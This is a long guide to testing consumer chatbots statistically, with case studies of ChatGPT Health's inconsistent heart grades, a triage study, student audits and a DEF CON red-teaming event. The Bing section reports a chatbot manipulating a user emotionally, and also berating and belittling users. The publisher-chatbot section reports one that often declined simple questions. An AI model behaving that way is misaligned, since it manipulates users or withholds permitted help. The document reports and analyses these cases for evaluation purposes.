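If a tester asks "What can I take for a headache?" in 20 new chats, the answers can reasonably be treated as independent trials for a claim about that question on that account. They shouldn't be counted as 20 independent trials for a claim about medical questions in general, because they all test the same question.

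### Printing the worst answer

A reviewer who tries many prompts and prints the worst answer shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is, because the transcript would look the same whether it came from her first attempt or her fortieth. If a chatbot invents a drug in 2% of its answers, a reviewer making 40 attempts has a 55% chance of finding at least one example.

A report of a chatbot's error is much more informative if it gives the number of attempts. Readers who learn that one of 40 answers named a drug that doesn't exist can calculate an observed rate of 2.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.4% to 13%. The rate is meaningful only if the tester chose the 40 prompts without regard to the answers. If she kept revising her questions until the chatbot made the error, the 40 attempts show how much effort that took, which is also worth reporting, but they don't estimate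 how often an ordinary user would see it.

The tester should also decide beforehand when to stop. Suppose many reviewers each keep asking until they get an invented drug, then report the rate as one divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate is 10%, their reported rates would average about 26%. One reviewer in ten would get an invented drug on the first attempt and report a rate of 100%.

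Selection can also happen when every reviewer is honest. If 20 people each run ten trials of a chatbot that fails 1% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them sees a failure. Anyone who does has something to report, while the others may decide they have nothing worth publishing.

Companies also select results, but they choose the favorable ones. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site. The study found that OpenAI, Meta and Google privately tested many variants of their models and released only the best ones' scores.

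A complete log can prevent selective reporting. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports for cash prizes. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could make misleading claims by submitting only the failures. Spot checks of the logs showed that several people's arguments didn't match their own data.

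The judges also had to separate a single failure from a pattern. They most often rejected reports because they demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. During the first day, the judges introduced two prizes, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. One security engineer started with single prompts and was frustrated when the judges turned them down. He later won two of the $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. His single prompts might have pointed to a systematic problem, but, as McGregor and colleagues note, they might also have reflected which attempts he chose to show.

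### A test that one person can run in a day

The following plan is for a reviewer who wants to know how often a chatbot invents medicines and whether a rival is better. It uses 20 prompts with short answers:

| Runs | Chats |
|---|---|
| Reviewed product, memory off, each prompt twice | 40 |
| Comparison product, memory off, each prompt twice | 40 |
| Reviewed product on a second account, memory off, each prompt once | 20 |
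| Reviewed product, memory on, each prompt once | 20 |
| Total | 120 |

If each chat takes two minutes to run and save and one minute to score, 120 chats take six hours. Long conversations would take much longer, so a reviewer who needs them will have to run fewer trials.

The tester writes her 20 prompts beforehand and sends a dated copy to an editor or friend, so that she can't drop the dull ones unnoticed. CJR advises newsrooms to design "fail tests" around the tasks they care about most, because results on one task may not carry over to a similar one. In CJR's 2025 tests, GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older OpenAI model at identifying the location shown in a picture. The 20 prompts should resemble questions that people really ask, so that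 the resulting rate is meaningful to ordinary users. Prompts designed to cause trouble belong in a separate list with its own score.

A tester can write some prompts in pairs that differ in one detail. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, June 2026), a set of guidelines published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, recommends a "swap test", in which the user repeats a prompt with a different stated concern or audience. The guidelines are for officials who use chatbots in their work, but the test suits reviewers equally well. A reviewer might ask about the same headache once as a worried parent and once as a nurse.

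Each prompt should go into a new chat. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of nutrition advice, shows how to do this with ordinary apps. In May 2026, the researchers put 58 questions to each chatbot, turned off memory where they could, saved each answer word for word, and deleted the exchange from the chat history before starting the next one. A reviewer comparing two products should also alternate between them and shuffle the order of the prompts. If she tests one product in the morning and the other in the afternoon, an update at lunchtime could affect only the second.

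The runs with memory on come last, because the app may store facts from them. They show how the product behaves for the reviewer, given whatever it has saved about her. The second account should preferably belong to someone who already uses the chatbot for other things, since a new account has no history. If the two accounts give clearly different answers, the reviewer's first account can't represent everyone's, but matching answers are still evidence from only two accounts out of millions.

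*Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* found that 63 of 89 studies made no repeat measurements. The nutrition researchers also asked each question only once, but they did so deliberately, to see what a member of the public would get on first contact. A second run shows how often the same prompt gets the same score, and it makes the estimated rate more precise. In Miller's example, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third. Even unlimited repeats would cut it by no more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Doubling the number of questions would cut it by half. A reviewer who has time left over and mainly wants a rate would therefore do better to write more prompts.

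The tester shouldn't count the two runs of 20 prompts as 40 independent trials. The simplest approach is to calculate the interval from the first run and use the second to report consistency.

The tester has to write the scoring rules before collecting any answers. Each rule should be specific enough for a second person to apply, such as "The answer names a medicine that doesn't appear in the national register under any brand or generic name" rather than "The answer is bad." That person should score at least some of the answers without knowing which product gave them. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which covered advice on bacterial vaginosis, clinicians scored the answers independently, and the researchers measured how well the clinicians agreed before settling the differences by consensus. A reviewer can do the same with a colleague and report how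 often they disagreed.

Before publication, the reviewer sends the company her prompts and the transcripts of the failed trials. The company may reply that it couldn't reproduce the problem. If the problem occurs in 10% of trials, the company has a 35% chance of not seeing it in ten attempts, so she should ask how many attempts it made.

If the company says it has fixed the problem, the reviewer should run the test again. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer* is a good model for keeping the method constant, since it used the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026, with the same wording, order and language. The reviewer should also add some new prompts, because the company may have fixed only the ones it received. She should retest the comparison product too. If both products have improved, the cause may be something they share, such as better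 web pages in their search results.

A drop in errors after the company replies may still be luck. Suppose a reviewer asked one question 20 times before the reply and got six bad answers, then asked it 20 times after the reply and got two. If nothing had changed and the eight bad answers had fallen at random between the two dates, a split at least this uneven would happen about 24% of the time. It helps to know how much the results vary when nobody claims to have changed the product. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots* tested five chatbots on dental questions on three dates, a week apart. A reviewer with a flexible deadline could likewise run her test twice, a week apart, before contacting the company.

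### What to publish

Medical researchers have had a checklist for studies of chatbots' health advice since 2025. It is called CHART, and according to *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, its developers consulted 531 people and arrived at 12 items with 39 subitems. A reviewer doesn't need all of them, but she should publish:

- The date and time of every chat, and the country she was in. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* describes its findings as outputs from a defined period, which readers shouldn't take as permanent rankings.
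- The product, the model name shown on the screen, and any version number. As *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out, the same chatbot name may refer to different models over time.
- The subscription plan, and whether she used the website or the phone app.
- The settings for memory, web search, custom instructions and any "thinking" mode. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* also recorded the browser version, and its researchers turned off automatic browser updates during the test.
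- Every prompt and the full transcript of every chat, with nothing cut from the beginning.
- The scoring rules, the score for each answer, and any disagreement between scorers.
- The number of attempts she planned, ran and discarded, with a reason for each discard. A chat that failed because her internet connection dropped is a fair discard. A refusal by the chatbot is a result and stays in.

Transcripts from a borrowed account may contain its owner's private details, and a transcript that shows how to get round a safeguard may help people who want to do harm. The tester can leave such material out, but she should still count the trial and explain what is missing.

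Most of what the tester records belongs in a spreadsheet that readers can download. The review itself needs only a sentence or two, such as "I asked each chatbot 20 questions about common medicines on 5 October, with memory off. One named a nonexistent drug in three of its answers, and the other in none."

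## Reviews by one journalist

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked ChatGPT Health to grade his heart health, and it gave him an F. OpenAI had launched this section of the ChatGPT app on 7 January, and it can read a user's fitness data and medical records. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran his column, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. Fowler had only his own account and health data to test with, but he found a fault that a reviewer who asked each question once would have missed.

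### From F to B on the same data

Fowler joined a short waiting list and then gave ChatGPT access to ten years of data from his Apple Watches, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He first asked for health recommendations and any red flags. ChatGPT told him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate and congratulated him on his sleep and activity. It gave him the F grade when he then asked for "simple scores for heart health and longevity".

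When the journalist asked whether he really deserved a failing grade, ChatGPT said no. It described the letter grade as a crude assessment based only on data from the device, and offered a more useful score if he connected the records from his doctor's office. He connected them, and the grade rose to a D.

Fowler both added his medical records and changed his question before he got the higher grade, so the records may not be what raised it. According to the column, he asked the second time for one score from A to F for his cardiovascular health over the last decade. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* quotes a longer prompt, with added requests for component scores and an evaluation of his longevity, and reports that this prompt produced the F. A full transcript would show which wording led to which grade.

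Later, he asked the same question and the grade went up to a C. As he kept asking, it varied between an F and a B. The rise from F to D could therefore have happened without the medical records. In these conversations, ChatGPT also failed to retain his sex, his age and some of his recent vital signs, and it sometimes left his blood tests out of its analysis although it had access to them.

Fowler ran the same test on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which had just begun to let paying users import the same kind of data. Claude first gave him a C. When he repeated the test, its grades ranged from C to B-.

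### What the doctors said

Fowler sent ChatGPT's report to his own doctor, who told him he was not an F. The doctor said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Fowler also showed the results to Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who writes about AI in medicine. Topol called the analysis "baseless".

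Topol objected to the evidence behind the grade. ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it relied heavily on his VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring VO2 max properly requires a treadmill and a mask. The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that the estimates can run low, by 13% on average. ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgement. Claude gave Fowler a less alarming C, but it also put too much weight on the VO2 max estimate, which it graded D+.

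Fowler himself noticed another problem when ChatGPT charted his resting heart rate over the decade. The line jumped whenever he had bought a new watch, which suggests that the watches measured differently. The "notable increase" that ChatGPT had warned him about may therefore have come partly from the devices.

One of Fowler's criticisms is weaker. His doctor ordered a new blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, and Fowler noted that neither chatbot had suggested it. MedCity News asked whether the test was necessary, since the same doctor had just called Fowler's risk very low and might have ordered it to reassure him.

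OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their products don't provide clinical assessments. Fowler replied that he hadn't asked for a diagnosis, only how he was doing, and that a chatbot unable to grade his heart health could have said so. Both products declined to estimate the age at which he might die, so they were able to refuse a question about his health.

### What the companies said and what the test proves

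OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't replicate the wild swings. It said that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make the answers more stable before offering the product beyond the waiting list. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary.

OpenAI's failure to replicate the swings is weak evidence against Fowler's account. Fowler doesn't report how many attempts the company made or whose data it used. If the swings depended on something in his records, such as the jumps between watches, a test account with cleaner data might not show them. OpenAI also conceded that the answers vary somewhat, so the disagreement is about how much they vary.

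Anthropic's reply is true, but a model with a strong preference for one grade would still give that grade nearly every time.

The column shows that ChatGPT Health could give the same person grades from F to B on essentially the same decade of heart data. Readers can tell without a cardiologist that at most one of those grades was right, and the doctor's opinion indicates that it wasn't the F.

It is unknown how often this happens, because Fowler wrote that he asked "again and again" but gave no count. The F might have come up in half of his attempts or in one of thirty. The missing count also weakens the comparison with Claude, because the range of grades tends to widen with more attempts. Suppose a chatbot gives an F 10% of the time and a B 10% of the time. Five attempts have a 15% chance of producing both grades, and twenty attempts have a 77% chance. If Fowler asked ChatGPT many more times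 than he asked Claude, Claude could have looked steadier even if it wasn't. One man's records also can't show what other users would get.

The column also can't show why the grades changed. Sampling alone could have produced a different letter each time. The forgotten age and sex suggest that the model may also have received different facts in different conversations. OpenAI said it had built ChatGPT Health with custom code that organises personal health data, so there is at least one stage between the records and the model where this could happen. Without Fowler's age and sex, the model couldn't judge whether his VO2 max was normal for a man of his age.

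A user could partly test this second explanation by typing the same age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol into every message. If the grades then varied much less, missing data would probably be part of the cause.

### A good result in the same week

The day after Fowler's column came out, Amy Gleason told an audience in San Francisco about a very different experience. Gleason is acting administrator of the US DOGE Service and an adviser to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs public health insurance. Her daughter Morgan, who is 27, has had a rare autoimmune disease since childhood and takes 21 medicines a day. Morgan had hoped to join a trial of CAR-T, a treatment that uses modified immune cells, but was rejected because her records also listed ulcerative colitis.

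MedCity News reported that Morgan uploaded her medical records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find her another trial, but it recommended the same one. It said she probably had a different, slower-moving form of colitis, which wouldn't exclude her. It also found an old note on a biopsy of her tonsils advising doctors to check for autoimmune disease. Her family said everyone had missed the note during the 15 months before her diagnosis.

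If this account is accurate, it shows that ChatGPT can find something valuable in a long medical record. It is harder to check than Fowler's because it came from the patient's mother at a company's event, without a transcript. It's also uncertain which product Morgan used. According to Feedbagel's *Trump administration pushes AI integration into American medicine amid accuracy concerns*, a summary of a news article, the new assessment got Morgan into the trial, and Gleason became a believer in AI "last summer". Gleason was already telling the story in January 2026, so that summer was 2025 at the latest, several months before ChatGPT Health existed. Morgan may have used the ordinary ChatGPT.

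The two stories are compatible because the tasks were different. Morgan needed ChatGPT to find particular facts in her records, and the trial's doctors could check its suggestion before acting on it. Fowler asked for an overall judgement, which there is no agreed method for making. He too liked ChatGPT Health for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. Also, a patient for whom ChatGPT found nothing would have had little reason to tell an audience about it.

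Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, was on the same panel and brought up Fowler's column as a warning. He called the tools useful but expected patients eventually to get something more specific to them than a general chatbot. Gleason answered that today's models are "the dumbest these models will ever be". That prediction about later versions may be right, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a grade from the current one.

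### The triage study

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a controlled study by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues. It tested the product's triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers collected their main results between 9 and 11 January, within days of the launch, so they weren't trying to check Fowler's column.

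The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then varied four details in each of the 60 cases: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative had played the problem down or raised a false alarm, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. Testing all 16 combinations of these details in each case produced 960 answers. The researchers used the ordinary website and started a new conversation for every prompt.

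Three doctors had independently decided the right level of urgency for each case. For half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and less than 1% of ChatGPT's answers to those fell below the lower one. The other half had a single right answer:

| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
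| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT overstated the urgency in 83 of its 128 answers (64.8%) about patients who could have stayed at home. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* correctly reports this as 65%, but epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an error rate of 35%, which is the share of correct answers. The confusion probably comes from the original paper's abstract, which mentions "the most dangerous failures" and then gives the percentages of correct answers. Most of the errors were by one level, and none sent a healthy person to the emergency department.

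The best-known finding is that ChatGPT understated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, describes this as more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. The figure comes from 64 answers about only two illnesses: an asthma attack that an inhaler hadn't stopped, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT understated the urgency in 28 of the 32 asthma answers and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis answers.

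After the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would reduce the share of answers that understated an emergency from 52% to 17%. Both percentages depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. But the study showed that ChatGPT Health repeatedly advised the asthma patient to see a doctor within a day or two when the three doctors wanted him in hospital. In some of those answers, it had pointed out an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough.

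The study also found a serious fault in how ChatGPT Health responded to people with suicidal thoughts. It is supposed to show them a banner with a link to a crisis line. For one patient, who had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

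### How far the study supports the column

Fowler asked the app to grade his long-term health from data he had connected to it, while the researchers typed in descriptions of invented patients and asked how soon each should see a doctor. Both found confident health advice that doctors considered wrong, so the study supports Fowler's general worry about the product. But it didn't repeat his test, so the swings in his grade from F to B remain one person's observation.

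The study wasn't designed to measure swings either, because the researchers asked each version of a question only once. But the 16 versions of a case were close to repeats, since the patient's medical facts were the same in all of them. When the cases described only symptoms, all 16 answers were right for ketoacidosis and 15 of 16 were wrong for asthma. When the ketoacidosis case included laboratory results, the answers split 11 to 5. These examples suggest that in triage ChatGPT Health was often consistently right or consistently wrong, which is a different fault from the one Fowler found.

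This steadiness also means that the 960 answers provide less information than one might expect from so many. One reviewer pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that changing the details had mostly made no difference, so the researchers hadn't really stress-tested the product 960 times.

### The argument over A, B, C or D

Critics of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* most often object to the answer format it required. The prompt, printed in the supplement, told ChatGPT to rely only on the message, give a short explanation, choose one letter from A to D, and state its confidence as a percentage. ChatGPT had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

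The reviewer who doubted the 960 trials also doubted that real patients write like this, and suggested letting ChatGPT answer freely. The researchers replied that a fixed format made the answers easy to score without interpretation. They acknowledged trying only one prompt template, and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar objection, telling Pulse Today, a British site for health professionals, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. NEWSru.co.il's *ChatGPT Health занижает серьезность примерно половины экстренных медицинских случаев* includes a fuller version of the reply, in which the company said it had designed the tool for a dialogue with follow-up questions.

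Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection. They took the 60 original cases, without the added details about friends or insurance, and put them to six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each case in the words of an ordinary patient and had a doctor check that the facts and the urgency hadn't changed. For the four emergency cases, the results depended strongly on the format:

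| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, with a letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

Most of the 50% came from the scoring, although it looks like a replication of the original 52%. In free text, the models told the ketoacidosis patient to check his ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the reading was high or he couldn't take one. Two other language models, instructed to score only the main recommendation, converted each answer to a letter. They scored many of these answers as C, the level for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to choose a letter for the same message, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

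In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues made the stronger claim that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. They based it on a smaller experiment with cases they had written with the help of language models. In that experiment, three of the five models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when they could write freely. In the larger test on the original cases, the models did slightly worse with free text than with letters, and the researchers withdrew the general claim. They still conclude that the answer format can raise or lower the measured error rate.

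Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent their prompts through the API and never tested ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so they can't say what it would have advised in free text. They also question whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department, since he could still speak in full sentences. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers didn't think he did, but the three doctors who set the original standard disagreed. Whether 28 of the 33 emergencies were really understated depends on who is right.

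A real conversation may not produce better advice than a single prompt, either. Lin summarises a British trial in which 1,298 adults received descriptions of medical problems and had to work out what to do. Three chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when researchers gave them the full descriptions. The figure fell to 34% when participants described the problems to the same chatbots in their own words, partly because they left out important details. These participants did no better than those who used their usual sources, typically a search engine. OpenAI's point about follow-up questions would be stronger with evidence that ChatGPT Health asks the right ones.

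The product has changed since these tests. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* calls it "Health in ChatGPT". To find out whether OpenAI kept its promise of more stable answers, someone would have to repeat Fowler's test on the new version and, this time, count the attempts.

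### Kevin Roose and Bing

Three years before Fowler's column, a chatbot's strange behaviour became front-page news after Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, had one long conversation with it. On the evening of 14 February 2023, Roose talked for about two hours with Microsoft Bing's new chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology and was then open only to testers. A week earlier he had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) withdrew that judgement and reported that the chatbot had told him its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. The newspaper published the whole transcript, about 10,000 words.

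Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he began after seeing screenshots from other people who were testing the chatbot's limits. He was looking for those limits too, and he conceded in the column that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. The main objection to his test is that strange answers are unsurprising when a person spends two hours steering a chatbot towards strange topics.

The objection is fair about frequency. Somebody who asked Bing for a restaurant was unlikely to meet Sydney, and Roose's conversation can't show how many users did. But steering doesn't fully explain what happened in the second hour. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click* (2023) quotes his account of trying to deflect the chatbot or change the subject, after which it returned to its love for him. When he said he was happily married, it answered, "You're married, but you don't love your spouse." His earlier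 messages may still have influenced the answers, but by then he was asking for something else and not getting it. A product that an ordinary user can't steer back to normal has a fault, even if the user did something unusual to get there.

Other users' reports also make it unlikely that Roose had simply talked the chatbot into all this. Fortune (2023) reported on 17 February that Bing had insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they corrected it. A week later, Fortune (2023) reported that months earlier, a previous version had told a user in India named Gupta that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta's experience suggests Microsoft could have found the problem earlier by paying attention to people already using the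 product.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023) recorded Microsoft's announcement on 18 February, two days after Roose's column. The company limited the length of conversations, which was practical because it didn't require knowing why the chatbot behaved as it did. The limit also prevented anyone from repeating Roose's two-hour test on the public version. Someone who didn't encounter the Sydney persona in the shorter conversations would have learned about the changed product, not the one Roose had used.

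### What a single reviewer does well

Fowler's records were messier than anything in the triage study. They covered ten years, included several watches whose readings differed, and were split between an app and a doctor's office. Ordinary users have data like that. A researcher who writes a tidy case with one set of lab results can't discover that a chatbot mistakes different readings from a new watch for a change in the user's heart.

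Long use helped both reviewers find faults they hadn't planned to test for, which a fixed list of questions might well have missed. Fowler noticed only after many conversations that the chatbot had forgotten his age and sex, and Roose's chatbot spent much of an hour on a subject he kept trying to leave. But when a reviewer follows whatever looks odd, the trials are hard to count.

Fowler also had two doctors check his results. His own doctor knew his medical history, and Topol, a cardiologist, could explain which measurements deserved little weight. Most users who get an F for their heart health don't have a cardiologist they can ask. The check was informal, since both doctors knew the grade came from a chatbot and neither scored a set of answers blind, but it still showed that the F was wrong for this patient and why ChatGPT gave it.

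A reviewer who signs the work can be questioned about it. The Ringer got Roose to explain how his conversation had started, and MedCity News challenged Fowler's point about the blood test. The companies also had someone to reply to. Fowler disclosed that his newspaper has a content partnership with OpenAI. Readers can also ask him how many times he asked for the grade, which is the most useful question his column left open.

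## Student reviews, class projects and youth audits

Students write much the same kind of review as professional journalists, usually with fewer trials and no specialist to consult. An early example is *ChatGPTrue or False?*, in which Mahoney, a master's student at Toronto Metropolitan University, checked three of ChatGPT's answers for the *Review of Journalism*, a Canadian journalism-school magazine. She held ChatGPT to the same standard as the magazine's fact-checkers, who confirm every statement with one primary source, such as a live video, or several secondary ones.

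Mahoney asked three questions and printed one answer to each. ChatGPT did well on the migration of monarch butterflies, but left out those that winter in California. It did worst on the most recent outbreak of plague. It named Madagascar in 2017 and wrote that most cases there were bubonic, when most were pneumonic. On the events of 6 January 2021, it got many of the basic facts right, but she objected that it blamed a complex event on one speech and used vague amounts such as "dozens".

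The plague answer is good evidence that ChatGPT could get an important medical fact wrong, and any reader can look the fact up. But Mahoney doesn't say in her notes whether the 2017 outbreak was the most recent, which is what she had asked. She also doesn't mention there that ChatGPT corrected her third question, which placed the riot at the White House instead of the Capitol.

All three of ChatGPT's answers needed corrections, but Mahoney writes that the magazine's own articles almost always change during fact-checking too. To find out whether ChatGPT was less accurate than a student writer, she would have needed to check three short student answers the same way.

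The choice of standard also affected the headline on the ChatGPT study by Cicek and colleagues, described earlier. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that ChatGPT judged about 80% of the claims correctly, which many teachers would mark as a B. The D comes from a correction for guessing. Random guessing would get 50% right, so ChatGPT earned 30 of the 50 points above chance, or 60%. Both figures are accurate, but a student who grades a chatbot has to say which one the grade is based on.

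### A course project on publishers' chatbots

*Chatbots from Major News Publishers*, an honours project for the course DH340, compared the chatbots that four publishers offer on their sites. On 11 March 2026, the student asked each chatbot how US oil prices had changed since the Iran war began. All four publishers had covered the subject.

According to the *Washington Post*'s chatbot, which gave the most figures, petrol had risen to $3.48 a gallon and Brent crude had reached nearly $120 a barrel before dropping below $90. Business Insider's chatbot listed oil as having passed $100 in one bullet point and fluctuating around $80 in the next, with no dates to explain the difference. *The Atlantic*'s chatbot described the topics of the magazine's articles but gave no prices.

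One question was enough to show that the chatbots are different kinds of product. *The Atlantic* labels its chatbot an experiment, and its main purpose is to direct readers to articles, so the missing price was probably not due to chance. The test can't show which chatbot is most accurate, because the student didn't check the figures against market prices.

The *Financial Times* chatbot's answer is missing from the project. When the student pasted it into a private document, a warning appeared that sharing the full text would breach the newspaper's terms. The warning also required any published extract to carry a statement that AI generated it and that the newspaper's staff hadn't checked it, so the student may have been able to publish a short quotation. Reviewers who want to publish complete transcripts should read the terms before choosing which products to test.

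The student then spent more time with the *Washington Post*'s chatbot and found that it often declined to answer even simple questions, though the project includes no count. On 16 April, the student asked about a former lieutenant governor of Virginia who had recently died. The newspaper had attributed its account of his erratic behaviour to court records. The chatbot mentioned only "records", and it was unclear whether they were the source for his behaviour or just for his drinking.

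A test that scored answers only as right or wrong would have missed this fault, since the student found nothing inaccurate in the answer. Someone who has studied how newspapers attribute their claims is more likely to notice it. This is only one example, so the project doesn't show whether the chatbot usually blurs its sources.

### One assignment for a group of students

In Argentina, Krauss and Schejtman worked with Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation, to have a group of students test chatbots between May and August 2025. On several days, the students asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about five stories from that day or the day before, such as a tax cut on mobile phones. The students all had the same topics but worded their own questions, some of which contained a deliberate mistake. The team scored the answers on ten variables, which included measures of accuracy, clarity, sources and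 editorialising.

The answers were usually right in general terms, but they often confused the year, so a question about a coming election got an answer about one held two years earlier. Some answers cited 25 sources and others none. Most of the sources were reputable, but they didn't always support the claims in the answer.

The chatbots also didn't always correct the deliberate mistakes in students' questions. For example, students asked why Argentina wouldn't use the D'Hondt system, a formula for turning votes into seats, in that October's elections. The premise was false, and a chatbot that accepted it could invent a reason. ChatGPT had corrected the false premise in Mahoney's question, but one correction doesn't show that a chatbot will catch the next mistake.

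The proportion of errors differed widely between scorers. Krauss and Schejtman suggest that the chatbots personalised their answers and that the students asked different questions. Both explanations are plausible, but a student who reported many errors may also have marked more strictly or received worse answers by chance. The exercise can't separate these causes because the wording, the account and the scorer all changed together.

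Strictness is the easiest cause to test, because several students can score the same answers. Krauss and Schejtman mention a suitable measure, Krippendorff's alpha, but didn't calculate it. It compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement that would result if the scores were shuffled at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two students score the same 100 answers and each marks 20 as wrong. If each had picked those 20 at random, they would disagree on about 32 answers. If they actually disagree on 16, half as many, alpha is about 0.5, even though they agree on 84% of the answers.

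Krauss and Schejtman call their data insufficient and recommend standard questions for a future study. A journalism professor, working alone, took that approach and described it in Bizcommunity's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*. Each morning in September 2025, the professor used the same French prompt to ask seven chatbots for Québec's five most important news events, with a source for each. Of 839 responses, 47% summarised the news accurately, and only 37% gave a complete and legitimate link.

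Testing seven chatbots over 30 mornings produces at most 210 chats, so the 839 responses must be individual news items, several from each chat. They carry less information than 839 independent trials would. The professor could use the same wording for a month, which is hard to arrange with a class, but a class has more people to score the answers and more accounts to test.

### Why two honest reviewers can disagree

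On a University of Pittsburgh website, an anonymous scholar describes asking ChatGPT how to please a reviewer who had criticised a paper. ChatGPT suggested some empty additions and attached several nonexistent sources. The scholar then tried Claude and found the result "miraculously useful". Usefulness is harder for others to check than whether a source exists, because it depends partly on who needs the advice.

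To study how people make such comparisons, Itzhak and colleagues ran the survey described earlier and collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. The collection shows that reviewers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. It can't show how common any habit is, because the researchers chose the 40 for variety. In the survey, 92% of respondents said they judged correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% how well the answer fitted their own way of working.

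The researchers' coding experiment, in which language models judged from the viewpoint of an imagined user, covered three users besides the beginner mentioned earlier. The table shows how often the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-20B:

| Imagined user | Original problems | Problems rewritten for that user |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% |
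| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% |

The beginner and the advanced developer disagreed almost completely about the original problems, although the wording was the same for both. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor.

If only one program worked, it won. Otherwise, the winner depended on seven qualities, which each user weighted from 1 to 5. The beginner gave clarity a 5, a human manner a 5, fit with her workflow a 2 and mental effort a 1. The developer gave clarity a 3, a human manner a 1, workflow fit a 5 and mental effort a 1.

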